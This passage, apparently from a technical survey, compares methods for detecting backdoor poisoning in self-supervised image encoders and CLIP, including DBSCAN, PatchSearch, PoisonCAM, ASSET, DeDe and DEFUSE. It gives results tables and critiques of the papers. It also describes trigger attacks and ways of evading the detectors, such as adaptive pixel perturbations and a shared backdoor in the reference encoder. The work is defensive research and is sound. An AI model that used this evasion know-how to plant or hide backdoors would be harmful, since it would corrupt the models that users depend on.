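| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | About 400 of 500 | About 200 |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 2,470 of 2,500 | About 4,700 |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 2,445 of 2,500 | About 190 |

The number of poisoned images explains much of this pattern. With N_min = 100 and 500 poisoned images, a core point needs about a fifth of them within a distance of 0.3. Images near the edge of the group are less likely to have that many neighbours, and about 100 go undetected. With 2,500 poisoned images, the threshold is much easier to meet. Setting N_min to 30 detects more of the 500 poisoned images but also flags many dense regions of clean images, so fewer than one in ten of the images removed are poisoned.

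A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate has no obvious way to choose between N_min = 30 and N_min = 100. The sharpest bend in the curve gives ε only after N_min is fixed. The choice can matter a lot, since an encoder retrained after filtering at the 1% poisoning rate had an attack success rate of 13.3% with N_min = 30 and 43.8% with N_min = 100.

OPTICS is a related method that does not depend on a single radius. It moves each time to the unvisited point that is easiest to reach from those already visited, and records the length of each step. A dense cluster appears as a run of short steps, and the defender can set the cut-off afterwards. On the CIFAR-10 data with 1% poison, OPTICS found 99.6% of the poisoned images and flagged 0% of the clean ones. It took 1.5 hours, while DBSCAN took about 10 seconds.

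This is the best result for any detector in Li and colleagues' study, but it comes from a single training method, dataset and poisoning rate.

### DIFT

Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *DIFT*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, look for dense poison while the encoder is still training. Their method needs ten trusted images of each class, called anchors. After each epoch, it does the following:

1. Embed the training images and find each one's k-distance. Keep the images with the smallest values as candidates.
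2. For each candidate, compute the average distance to the anchors of each class and take the smallest of these averages.
3. Fit a mixture of bell curves to these distances and keep the candidates that are far from every class.
4. Compare the result with that of the previous epoch and keep only the images in both, until the set stops changing.
5. Label the remaining candidates as poisoned and the anchors as clean, then spread these labels to images with similar embeddings.

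DBSCAN also flags clean images in dense regions. The anchors address this weakness because those images should lie close to the anchors of their own class. In Zhu and colleagues' example from SimCLR on CIFAR-10, distances to the anchors separated the poisoned candidates well from the clean ones.

That separation and the entanglement in the same kind of encoder could both be real, because DIFT only compares the poison with the densest clean images, which probably lie near the centre of their class. Poison towards the edge of the target class could be far from those images and still be among the neighbours of more typical clean images.

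Once the method has found the poison, it briefly trains the encoder to push the poisoned embeddings apart by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

where the x's are the embeddings of the n detected images. The first term is the negative of their average distance from one another, with a small constant ε for numerical stability. The second term keeps the embeddings from growing without limit. Training then continues on the remaining data. This step is essential. Without it, the attack success rate for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 was still 86.4%.

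Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT with SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL at a poisoning rate of 1%. The table gives the success rates of CTRL, the frequency-pattern attack, with SimCLR. The second defence combines the DBSCAN filter with pruning, which removes the parts of the network most sensitive to small changes in the input.

| Dataset | No defence | DBSCAN filter and retraining | The same, plus pruning | DIFT |
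|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% |

Across all three training methods, DIFT left success rates of 0.0–5.3% and reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.1–4.4 percentage points.

The comparison probably understates how well the DBSCAN filter can perform. Its 47.4% on CIFAR-10 is close to the 43.8% that Li and colleagues got with N_min = 100, which they used as an example of a bad setting. Their better setting gave 13.3%, which is still higher than DIFT's 2.0% but much closer to it.

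Detection also starts later than "early training" suggests, since the paper's example counts detected images from epoch 100 to epoch 140, when the encoder has already learned a good deal. The anchors also limit where the method applies, because it uses ten images per class. These are easy to find for CIFAR-10, but a web dataset like CC3M has no fixed list of classes.

Zhu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why poison becomes dense. It gives an upper bound on the expected distance between two embeddings, and the bound falls as the poisoning rate γ rises. In the proof, however, γ appears only in the factor

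$$1-\gamma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)$$

where C, which is at least 1, describes how strongly the attack makes different inputs alike. At a rate of 1%, γ² is 0.0001, so this factor stays above 0.9999 however large C is. The bound is practically the same as with no poison at all. It can't explain the dense groups that the experiments found at 1%, and the measurements are much better evidence for them than the theorem.

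### Choosing a density signal

For CLIP, the evidence favours looking for sparse neighbourhoods in random batches. SLOF works well with ResNet-50, but with ViT-B/16 it makes sense to compute k-distance as well, since each catches attacks that the other ranks poorly. A defender who can't rule out high poisoning rates can use a larger k, such as 256, because in Huang and colleagues' tests the accuracy of k-distance, SLOF and DAO changed little between k = 16 and k = 256 at the low rates they mainly studied.

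For SimCLR and similar encoders with about 1% poison, the defender should look for dense groups across the whole dataset. OPTICS is a good choice if the dataset is small enough, and DIFT is a good choice if the defender controls the training and has some trusted images of each class. DBSCAN is much faster than OPTICS but needs a suitable N_min. SLOF is a poor choice because samples in a large, dense group can get ordinary scores.

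When image-only encoders are trained on less poison, the number of poisoned images probably matters more than the rate. In CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.01% means five images, which is too few to form a DBSCAN cluster of 30, and a search for outliers would miss them among the clean images of their class. In the full ImageNet dataset, a rate of 0.1% means about 1,300 images, which could form a dense group even though the rate is lower than in Li and colleagues' tests. Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested a dataset of that size.

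## Does altering an image expose a hidden trigger?

Some detectors alter images and measure how the embeddings or a model's outputs change, whereas density scores use the images unaltered. If pasting a patch from one image onto hundreds of unrelated images moves their embeddings to the same region, the patch may well be a trigger.

### PatchSearch

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, introduced PatchSearch, which looks for poisoned samples in an unlabelled training set without any trusted images. It works as follows:

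1. Train an encoder on the suspect data and sort the embeddings into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
2. Pick two random images from each cluster. For each one, make a heatmap of the areas that contribute most to its similarity to the cluster's centre, using a standard tool called Grad-CAM. Cut out the hottest square, 60 × 60 pixels.
3. Paste the square onto 1,000 other images and count how many of them move to the cluster that the square came from. This count is the poison score.
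4. Give each cluster the highest score among its sampled images and drop the lowest-scoring quarter of the clusters. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining clusters until none are left.
5. Take the squares from the 20 highest-scoring images and paste them onto training images at random positions. Train a small classifier to distinguish these from unaltered images, then remove every training image that it labels as pasted.

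The images in step 3 lie close to their own cluster centres, so a weak patch will not move them out of those clusters. Step 5 is needed because the search scores only about 8,000 of the 127,000 images in ImageNet-100. Even when Tejankar and colleagues scored every image, the ranking alone sometimes mixed clean images with poisoned ones.

One reason may be that ordinary objects can act like triggers. In an encoder trained on clean data, a patch from a picture of chimes moved 690 of the other images. A high score therefore justifies inspecting the patch but doesn't prove an attack.

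Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch mainly on the patch attack of Saha and colleagues, using a 50 × 50 pixel patch that covers about 5% of the image. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, with a ViT-B encoder trained by MoCo v3, PatchSearch found 98.8% of the poisoned images at a precision of 48.3%. Retraining on the remaining data reduced the attack success rate from 34.5% to 0.8%, compared with 0.5% for a clean encoder. The search took 1.5 hours, while training the encoder took about 16 hours.

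PatchSearch also removes images from datasets that contain no poison. On a clean dataset, it discarded about 6,000 images, or 5%, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.2%. To find out whether an attack took place, a defender has to inspect the top-ranked squares.

Detection also depends on the size of the square, and was best near the trigger's true size, which the defender doesn't know. Tejankar and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one whose poison scores have the largest standard deviation relative to their mean, because most squares get similar scores when the size is badly chosen. In all four cases they tested, this rule picked the size that worked best.

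### PoisonCAM

Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, kept most of this procedure but replaced the heatmap. Their method, PoisonCAM, finds the suspicious square by covering parts of the image:

1. Black out a random 60 × 60 square and check which cluster the masked image falls into. Do this with 256 different masks.
2. Find the cluster that contains most of the masked copies. A mask scores 1 if its copy falls into any other cluster. Otherwise it scores between 0 and 1, depending on how far its copy lies from the cluster's centre compared with the other copies.
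3. Give each pixel the average score of the masks that covered it, and cut out the square with the highest total.
4. Paste the square onto other images, search the clusters and train a classifier, much as in PatchSearch.

If m_j is 1 where mask j covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and a_j is the mask's score, then the map of pixel scores is

$$A=\frac{\sum_j m_j\,a_j}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Suppose four masks cover a pixel in the trigger and score 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The pixel gets their average, 0.75. A background pixel whose masks score 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.1 gets only 0.1.

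Masking measures the effect of each region directly, but it takes more computation than a heatmap. At 256 masks per image, 8,000 images require about two million extra passes through the encoder.

### What the 96% measures

The paper's headline result is 96% accuracy in detecting triggers on poisoned ImageNet-100, compared with 3% for PatchSearch. Accuracy here means the share of each method's 100 highest-ranked squares that contained any part of the trigger, not the share of poisoned images that the method found. Both figures come from one experiment, with Rottweiler as the target class and a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

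Both methods train their classifiers on only their top 20 squares. PoisonCAM's included 19 that contained at least part of the trigger, while PatchSearch's included 2. Counting partial overlaps doesn't inflate PoisonCAM's result much, since its top squares covered nearly the whole trigger.

The result for PatchSearch is hard to reconcile with its original paper, where an average of 96.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned in the same kind of test. Qian, Xue and colleagues reran the official code on encoders they trained themselves. The table compares the final classifiers' results, averaged over ten target classes.

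| Method and poisoning rate | Poison found | Precision | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, original paper, 0.5% | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
| PatchSearch, rerun, 0.5% | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 |
| PoisonCAM, 0.5% | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 |
| PatchSearch, original paper, 1% | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 |
| PatchSearch, rerun, 1% | 99.0% | 20.9% | 10,741 |
| PoisonCAM, 1% | 99.1% | 64.3% | 2,215 |

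PoisonCAM performed about as well as PatchSearch did in the PatchSearch paper. It did much better only against a rerun of PatchSearch, so the evidence favours PoisonCAM mainly as the more dependable method.

The final encoders also differed less than one would expect from the figures of 96% and 3%. Those figures are for Rottweiler, where the attack success rate fell from 63.9% to 0.4% with the rerun of PatchSearch and to 0.5% with PoisonCAM. Two good squares out of 20 were apparently enough to train a useful classifier. PatchSearch did worse on some other targets. For "laptop", the attack still succeeded 24.5% of the time after PatchSearch, compared with 2.4% after PoisonCAM. Averaged over all ten classes, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time without a defence, 4.8% after the rerun of PatchSearch and 0.7% after PoisonCAM.

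### Why the number of clusters matters

Qian, Xue and colleagues assume that covering the trigger moves an image from the trigger's cluster to the cluster of its true class. But the poisoned images in this attack already belong to the target class. If that class is Rottweiler, covering the patch will change an image's cluster only if the patched Rottweilers have clusters separate from those of other Rottweilers.

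That is plausible with 1,000 clusters. ImageNet-100 has 100 classes, so each class gets about ten clusters, and each cluster holds about 127 images. The 650 poisoned images could fill about five clusters. This is consistent with the dense groups of poisoned images in SimCLR encoders. It may also explain why fine clustering helps where activation clustering, which splits a whole class in two, did not.

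With 100 clusters, PatchSearch gave erratic results. In one series of tests with "ambulance" as the target, Tejankar and colleagues dropped 17% of the clusters in each round and varied the number of images sampled per cluster. Of the top 20 images, 0% were poisoned with two images per cluster, 80% with four, 0% with eight and 100% with ten. These swings suggest that the result depends heavily on which images the search happens to sample, which may also partly explain the poor rerun. With 1,000 clusters, the search usually worked well once it had scored more than 6% of the dataset.

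Poisoned images would be hard to find at any setting if there were only a few of them. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, ImageNet-100 would contain about 13, too few to fill a cluster. A search that scores a random 6% of the images would include, on average, less than one of them. The defender could score every image, but that would take about 16 times as long.

Zhou and colleagues noted in 2026 that earlier studies give little insight into how poisoned samples reshape clusters, so nobody can predict with much confidence when the clusters that PatchSearch and PoisonCAM rely on will form.

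### Triggers that don't fit in a square

Tejankar and colleagues state that PatchSearch is only for patch triggers smaller than the objects in the pictures, but it can work even when several triggers together cover a large area. When they pasted five copies of the trigger on each poisoned image, covering about 25% of it, PatchSearch reduced the number of misclassified test images from 1,997 to 42, out of 4,950. Each copy was a complete trigger, so copying one square of the image was enough to transfer the trigger to another image.

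Pasting or masking a square would probably not expose a faint pattern spread across the whole image, such as CTRL's. A 60 × 60 square covers only 7% of a 224 × 224 image. Pasting it onto another image transfers a small piece of the pattern, which is probably too weak to change that image's cluster. Masking it leaves 93% of the pattern in place, so the original image's cluster is unlikely to change. Neither paper tested this kind of trigger.

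Zhou and colleagues point out that some newer attacks use a different trigger for each sample. Masking might still locate such a trigger if it is compact. But both methods rely for their scores on pasting the trigger onto other images, which could fail because a trigger made for one image may not work on another.

PatchSearch also needs a backdoor that works. The patch attack succeeded only 14.2% of the time on a ResNet-18 encoder trained with MoCo v2, and Tejankar and colleagues could not reliably use that encoder to find the poison. They instead searched the data with a ViT-B encoder, which was easier to attack, and then trained the ResNet-18 on the filtered data. The most robust encoder is therefore a poor choice for the search.

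### Masking a single input

Masking can also reveal a triggered input to a trained encoder when the user has no training data to search. *TrojanDec* (Liu, Wang and Jia, 2025) slides a square of random noise across the image and compares the embedding of each masked copy with that of the original. It uses random noise because an attacker who knew the mask's pattern could use it as the trigger.

The similarities between an image and its masked copies form one group if the image is clean and two if it contains a trigger. In one example, most similarities were above 0.9 when the trigger was largely visible but below 0.7 when the mask covered at least a quarter of it. TrojanDec runs k-means with one and two clusters, and flags the image if two clusters fit the similarities much better than they would fit random numbers spread evenly over a range. It can then use an image generator to fill in the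 masked area of the copy that differs most from the original.

TrojanDec needs no clean images and no access to the encoder's weights. Against the BadEncoder attack, it missed at most 1.1% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged at most 1.0% of clean ones across six combinations of small-image datasets. On a backdoored version of OpenAI's CLIP, it missed at most 1.2% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged at most 1.7% of clean ones.

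Detection still works when the trigger is somewhat larger than the mask. With a 15 × 15 mask, the miss rate rose only slightly when the trigger grew from 10 × 10 to 16 × 16 pixels. A mask that is too large is a bigger problem, because it covers a good part of the trigger at almost every position. No masked copy then keeps the trigger intact, and the second group disappears.

The same reasoning suggests that TrojanDec would miss a trigger spread across the whole image, since every mask would remove a similar share of it. Liu and colleagues tested an overlaid pattern, but the attack itself worked poorly on two of the three tasks, so the test provides little evidence of how well the detector handles such triggers. They leave triggers that aren't patches to future work.

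*BackdoorIDS* (2026) masks a growing share of the input instead of moving a fixed-size mask. The embedding of a clean image drifts gradually as the masked area grows. The embedding of a triggered image hardly moves at first, because the trigger determines it, then jumps once the mask disables the trigger. BackdoorIDS clusters the sequence of embeddings with DBSCAN and flags the input if it finds more than one cluster.

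Progressive masking removes the need to match the mask to the trigger's size, but it still depends on a sudden change. If a whole-image trigger lost its effect gradually as the mask grew, the sequence could look like that of a clean image.

### ASSET and the trusted set

ASSET, the detector by Pan and colleagues, makes no assumption about the trigger's shape. It doesn't alter the images but relies on its network's opposite goals for trusted and suspect data. On unlabelled data, both goals use the variance of the network's k outputs:

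$$L(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\right)^2$$

Here f_i(x) is the i-th output for image x and f̄(x) is the average of the outputs. For example, the outputs (2, 2, 2) have variance 0, and the outputs (5, 1, 0) have variance of about 4.7. Training lowers the variance on trusted images and raises it on suspect ones, and the two effects largely cancel out for clean images.

This simple version fails when poison is rare, because a batch of suspect data then contains few poisoned images or none. It also fails when the network trains for so long that it memorises which images belong to which set. Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner step:

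1. Update the network to lower the variance on a batch of trusted images.
2. Embed a trusted batch and a suspect batch with the poisoned encoder. Train a very small network to tell the two batches apart. It can't be confident about clean images, since both batches contain them, so keep the suspect images about which it is most confident.
3. Update the main network to raise the variance on those images only.
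4. Repeat, then compute the variance for every suspect image. Set aside the half with the highest values, fit a bell curve to the rest, and flag all images whose variance is very unlikely under that curve.

The last step works without knowing the poisoning rate, as long as less than half of the data is poisoned. The table gives the share of poisoned samples that ASSET found on CIFAR-10, with the false positive rate in brackets.

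| Training method | Checkerboard patch | Coloured patch | CTRL | CTRL success rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.5% (0.67%) | 96.0% (0.25%) | 97.4% (0.69%) | 2.5% |
| MoCo v3 | 91.3% (0.49%) | 96.9% (0.20%) | 98.2% (0.32%) | 3.7% |
| BYOL | 95.9% (0.22%) | 95.8% (0.35%) | 94.6% (0.57%) | 4.4% |
| MAE | 97.2% (0.67%) | 98.2% (0.50%) | 97.2% (0.73%) | 3.4% |

For CTRL with SimCLR, these rates amount to about 487 of the 500 poisoned images and 340 clean ones. The paper gives the poisoning rate for the patches as 0.5% in one place and 5% in another. The attacker poisoned half of one class, which is 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, so 5% must be right.

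ASSET is the only one of these detectors with good results against a whole-image trigger in a self-supervised encoder. In labelled training, it also found 95.6% of the poisoned images from an attack that uses a different trigger for each image. It did worse on WaNet's warped images, finding 90.7% of them and wrongly flagging 8.1% of the clean images.

Pan and colleagues argue that if poisoned images never occur naturally, the distributions of clean and poisoned images don't overlap, so a perfect detector must exist. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that a defender can learn such a detector from 1,000 trusted images, so that claim depends on the experiments.

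The checkerboard patch barely created a backdoor in the MAE encoder, raising the number of misclassified test images from 70 with no attack to 83. ASSET still found 97.2% of the poisoned samples, so it probably detects that these images differ from the trusted set, whether or not the encoder has learned to respond to the trigger.

This is useful for cleaning a dataset, but it makes the choice of trusted images critical. Pan and colleagues took theirs from the CIFAR-10 test set, which matches the clean training data very closely. If a trusted set for web images contained no penguins, ordinary penguin pictures might keep a high variance and get flagged. If an attacker slipped triggered images into the trusted set, training would lower the variance on those too, and poisoned images could pass as clean. The trusted images don't need labels, but someone has to know that they are clean and representative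 of the rest of the data.

### Cleansing data without finding the poison

A defender can also alter every training image to try to disable the trigger. Tejankar and colleagues tested i-CutMix, which pastes a random piece of one image onto another during training. With the ViT-B encoder, i-CutMix alone cut the patch attack's success rate from 34.5% to 4.9% and raised accuracy on clean images from 70.6% to 75.6%. Combining it with PatchSearch reduced the success rate to 0.4%.

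When Tejankar and colleagues pasted black boxes or random noise instead of pieces of real pictures, the attack stayed about as strong, so covering the trigger does not explain why i-CutMix works. They think that pieces of real pictures force the encoder to rely on the whole image rather than on one small area. Consistent with this, the strongest patch from the chimes pictures moved 46 images when the encoder had trained with i-CutMix, down from 690. If they are right, i-CutMix may do little against a trigger that covers the whole image.

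*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) presents UPure, a method better suited to such patterns. It is designed for models that learn from a few trusted labelled images and many untrusted unlabelled ones. Before training, UPure converts each unlabelled image to frequencies, alters the high ones, which hold the fine detail, and converts the result back to an image. This requires no poison detector or extra clean data. However, it assumes that the trigger depends on fine detail, so an attacker who used coarser patterns might get around it.

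## Does an embedding still match the image it came from?

A picture of a cat that contains a backdoor trigger can have an embedding like that of an aeroplane, so the embedding doesn't match the picture. A defender who could turn the embedding back into a picture would expect to see something like an aeroplane, and could compare it with the original. This test works on a single input, so it doesn't need a group of poisoned images that cluster together or stand apart from clean ones.

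### DeDe

Hou and colleagues presented DeDe, a detector based on this idea, at the CVPR conference in 2025. An embedding of a few hundred numbers doesn't contain enough detail to redraw an image, so DeDe also uses a few small pieces of the original. These supply colour and texture but usually include little of the trigger. The method has four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled auxiliary images. They can come from the encoder's training data, if less than 1% of them are poisoned, or from an unrelated public dataset.
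2. Embed each image with the suspect encoder, then hide 90% of the image.
3. Train a decoder to redraw the whole image from the embedding and the visible pieces. The suspect encoder stays unchanged.
4. To check a new input, hide 99% of it, redraw it and measure the error. Flag the input if the error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training.

The error is the squared distance between the pixels of the two images:

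$$\ell(x)=\big\lVert x-h_d\big(f(x),\,h_e(M\odot x)\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here f is the suspect encoder, M is the mask that hides most of the image x, h_e is a network that encodes the visible pieces, and h_d is the decoder. Hiding more of the image in step 4 makes the decoder depend more on the embedding. If the image is split into 196 pieces, about two remain visible, compared with about 20 in training. This also makes clean images harder to redraw, and the factor of 1.5 has to allow for that.

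The table gives DeDe's AUROC on five attacks. DRUPE, which is related to BadEncoder, makes triggered embeddings resemble clean ones, and BadCLIP attacks CLIP with an optimised trigger. The decoder was trained on either the dataset the attacker used or STL-10, an unrelated set of photographs.

| Attack | Same dataset, 50% triggered | STL-10, 50% triggered | Same dataset, 1% triggered | STL-10, 1% triggered |
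|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.853 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.979 |
| Patch attack on CLIP | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BadCLIP | 0.925 | 0.798 | 0.903 | 0.936 |

The share of triggered images shouldn't affect the AUROC, so the jump from 0.798 to 0.936 for BadCLIP suggests results can vary a good deal between runs. ASSET scored between 0.555 and 0.978 in the 50% test, but it assumes less than half the data is poisoned. Its score on BadCLIP rose from 0.773 to 0.943 in the 1% test.

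DeDe's results look better than a user could expect, for two reasons. In the 50% test with the same dataset, its true and false positive rates add up to almost exactly 100% for every attack (93.1% and 6.9% for BadEncoder, for instance). This happens when a detector flags half of the images, so the reported rates probably come from a threshold that suited the test rather than from the factor of 1.5. Hou and colleagues also changed the settings for CTRL, which a user who doesn't know the attack can't do. They hid only 75% of each image in training and added embeddings of random noise, because CTRL's triggered images lay far from the clean ones in their encoder.

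The redrawn images didn't clearly show the target class either. For DRUPE they contained the trigger pattern, and for the patch attack on CLIP they were missing a grid of pixels. The large errors may therefore come from unusual embeddings as much as from a mismatch between cats and aeroplanes.

### Weaker results in later tests

Other researchers have had less success with DeDe. *BackdoorIDS* reports that, with STL-10 as the auxiliary data, DeDe flagged 89.0% of BadEncoder's triggered inputs and 18.5% of the clean ones. Against BadVision, which attacks the image encoder of a vision-language model with a faint pattern across the image, DeDe flagged 7.0% of the triggered inputs and 29.7% of the clean ones.

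*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) tested DeDe on a backdoor that stays dormant until a user fine-tunes the encoder (trains it further for a new task). Filtering with DeDe cut the attack success rate on a ResNet-50 from 87.1% to 17.7%, but only because DeDe also rejected 79% of clean inputs. On the inputs it accepted, the attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time. With CLIP, DeDe rejected 89% of clean inputs. Its AUROC was close to chance for both encoders.

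*DEFUSE*, which introduces a newer detector of the same name, also reports poor results for DeDe and links them to image size. Its tests used 224 × 224 images, while it reports that the original DeDe experiments used 64 × 64. Larger images are harder to redraw, so pixel errors become less reliable. However, Hou and colleagues list 224 × 224 inputs for their CLIP experiments, where DeDe performed perfectly on the patch attack. At least some of those inputs seem to have been small pictures enlarged to fit. Enlarged pictures contain little fine detail, so both accounts could be right if detail matters more than the number of pixels.

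The visible pieces may also reveal so much of the image that the decoder can redraw it well while largely ignoring the embedding. *DEFUSE* supports this with a test on 32 × 32 images of traffic signs. With a trigger 4 pixels wide, DeDe's redrawn images closely resembled the originals and its AUROC fell to 0.824, although the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

### DEFUSE

DEFUSE, presented at the ACM Multimedia conference in November 2026, shows the decoder no part of the original image. It relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. Such generators normally follow a text prompt. DEFUSE puts the suspect embedding in the prompt's place:

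1. Embed a set of ordinary images with the suspect encoder. Use a linear layer to convert each embedding into four vectors of the kind that the generator normally gets from a prompt.
2. Train this layer, and the parts of the generator that use the prompt, to produce images like the originals. Leave the rest of the generator as it was.
3. For a new input x, generate an image x̂ from its embedding alone.
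4. Embed x and x̂ with a separate reference encoder φ, and flag the input if the two embeddings differ too much.

The score is the cosine similarity between those two embeddings:

$$s(x)=\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(\hat x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(\hat x)\rVert},\qquad \hat x=G(f(x))$$

G is the generator, by default Stable Diffusion XL, and φ is DINOv2, a large public self-supervised encoder. A low score suggests that the image is poisoned. For example, if a cat image containing the trigger has an aeroplane's embedding, the generator produces an aeroplane from f(x), while φ(x) still represents a cat.

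The generator can already produce natural images, so step 2 only has to train it to use the suspect encoder's embeddings. The main experiments used clean images from 900 ImageNet classes for this training. Adding as many as 30,000 triggered images, about 3.3% of the set, made little difference to detection. Detection also worked on unfamiliar kinds of images, with AUROCs of 0.90 for chest X-rays, 0.95 and 0.96 for two sets of aerial photographs, and 0.98 for skin lesions.

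### Why pixel distance fails

An embedding records what an image shows much better than where each part is, so a generator may draw the right kind of object in the wrong place. The squared pixel distance from the original can then be larger than if the object were missing. For example, a strip of four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0), has one bright object at the left. A copy with the object one pixel to the right, (0, 1, 0, 0), has a squared distance of 2 from the original. A uniform grey strip, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), has no object, but its squared distance is only 0.75.

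*DEFUSE* compares several ways to measure the difference between the original and generated images. The table gives AUROCs for three attacks.

| Comparison | Patch attack on CLIP | CTRL | BadEncoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.735 | 0.605 | 0.689 |
| Match between images and generated captions, scored with CLIP | 0.958 | 0.831 | 0.890 |
| Encoder trained with labels | 0.981 | 0.885 | 0.822 |
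| DINOv2 | 0.997 | 0.902 | 0.931 |

Pixel distance also penalises busy pictures. Across 150,000 web images, simple statistics such as contrast and texture explained about 50% of the variation in pixel distance, but only 7% of the variation in DINOv2 similarity. DINOv2 similarity is still lower for crowded scenes and images without a clear main object, so a detector that uses it is likely to raise more false alarms on them.

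*DEFUSE* also gives a mathematical argument against pixel distance. For a vector of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the length divided by √n approaches 1 as n grows, so distances between such vectors become nearly equal. But pixels in real images are far from independent, so the measured AUROCs are better evidence.

### Seven attacks in a balanced test

The table gives the AUPRC of four detectors on ImageNet pictures. The local outlier detector works on CLIP by looking for sparse neighbourhoods. DECREE tries to reconstruct the trigger from the encoder. BLTO is a data-poisoning attack that optimises its trigger to survive the random alterations during training.

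| Attack | DECREE | Local outliers | DeDe | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack on an image-only encoder | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Patch attack on CLIP | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

The weakest detectors had a precision of about 50%, so half of the images probably carried a trigger. Scores near 0.5 are therefore no better than chance, and DEFUSE leads by a wide margin on most attacks.

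DEFUSE's error rates are less impressive. On the patch attack against an image-only encoder, it caught 85.2% of the triggered images with a precision of 81.0%. If the test set had equal numbers of clean and triggered images, DEFUSE must also have flagged about 20% of the clean ones. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 8% for the patch attack on CLIP and 15–23% for the other five attacks. At these rates, false alarms would far outnumber true ones if triggered inputs were rare.

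The local outlier detector still failed on most attacks in a test with far less poison. Such a test may be fairer to this detector than a balanced one, because a triggered image looks less isolated when many others surround it.

### With 1% poison

In the harder test, only 1% of the data was poisoned and each method could discard at most 10% of the data. Discarding 10% of the images at random would find about 10% of the poisoned ones. The table gives the share that each method found.

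| Attack | PatchSearch ranking | Local outliers | DeDe | DEFUSE | DEFUSE plus classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch attack on an image-only encoder | 23.1% | 8.5% | 12.2% | 43.8% | 99.8% |
| BadEncoder | 27.9% | 13.6% | 15.9% | 39.4% | 99.9% |
| Patch attack on CLIP | 11.5% | 93.8% | 16.0% | 92.6% | 100.0% |
| BadCLIP | 8.7% | 19.5% | 9.3% | 73.4% | 99.9% |

The local outlier detector and DEFUSE were the only methods that stopped an attack without further help. They stopped only the patch attack on CLIP, cutting its success rate from 95.2% to 2.1% and 0.0%, respectively. Against the other attacks, finding part of the poison helped little. DEFUSE found 73.4% of BadCLIP's poison, but the attack's success rate fell only from 88.9% to 73.1%. For the patch attack on an image-only encoder, the rate fell only from 51.2% to 49.1%.

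The last column shows the results when DEFUSE also trains a classifier to recognise poisoned images, with the help of 10,000 clean ones. This step is borrowed from PatchSearch. With it, DEFUSE found almost all the poison, and every attack's success rate fell to 0.1% or less. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. The shared trigger is probably so easy to learn that the classifier needs only a rough first selection of suspect images. Using the same step, PatchSearch found 98.3% of the poison from the patch attack on an image-only encoder, but only 17.8% of the poison from BadCLIP, where its first selection was no better than random.

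These results are excellent, but they weaken the claim that DEFUSE needs almost no prior knowledge, because a defender with 10,000 images known to be clean is in a much better position than one with only a downloaded encoder.

### An attacker who knows the detector

*DEFUSE* also tests an attacker with full access to the detector. This attacker changes each pixel of an input by up to 16/255 of the brightness range to make DINOv2's embeddings of the original and generated images more similar. The attack lowered the AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the altered images raised it to 0.90.

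The recovery is encouraging but not conclusive. A defender doesn't know which inputs an attacker has altered, so they would have to add noise to all of them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the attacker's limit, so it would probably distort clean images too. The attacker in this test didn't prepare for the noise, but one who expected it could look for changes that survive it. The plot of the scores covers only 50 images.

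### Trusting the reference encoder

DEFUSE compares images using DINOv2, so it depends on DINOv2 embedding triggered images correctly. Suppose an attacker has planted the same backdoor in both DINOv2 and the suspect encoder, with bananas as the target class. The suspect encoder gives a triggered image of a cat the embedding of a banana, and the generator produces a banana image from it. DINOv2 also places the triggered cat image among bananas, so the two images appear to match and the input passes. A backdoor in DINOv2 with a different trigger wouldn't have this effect.

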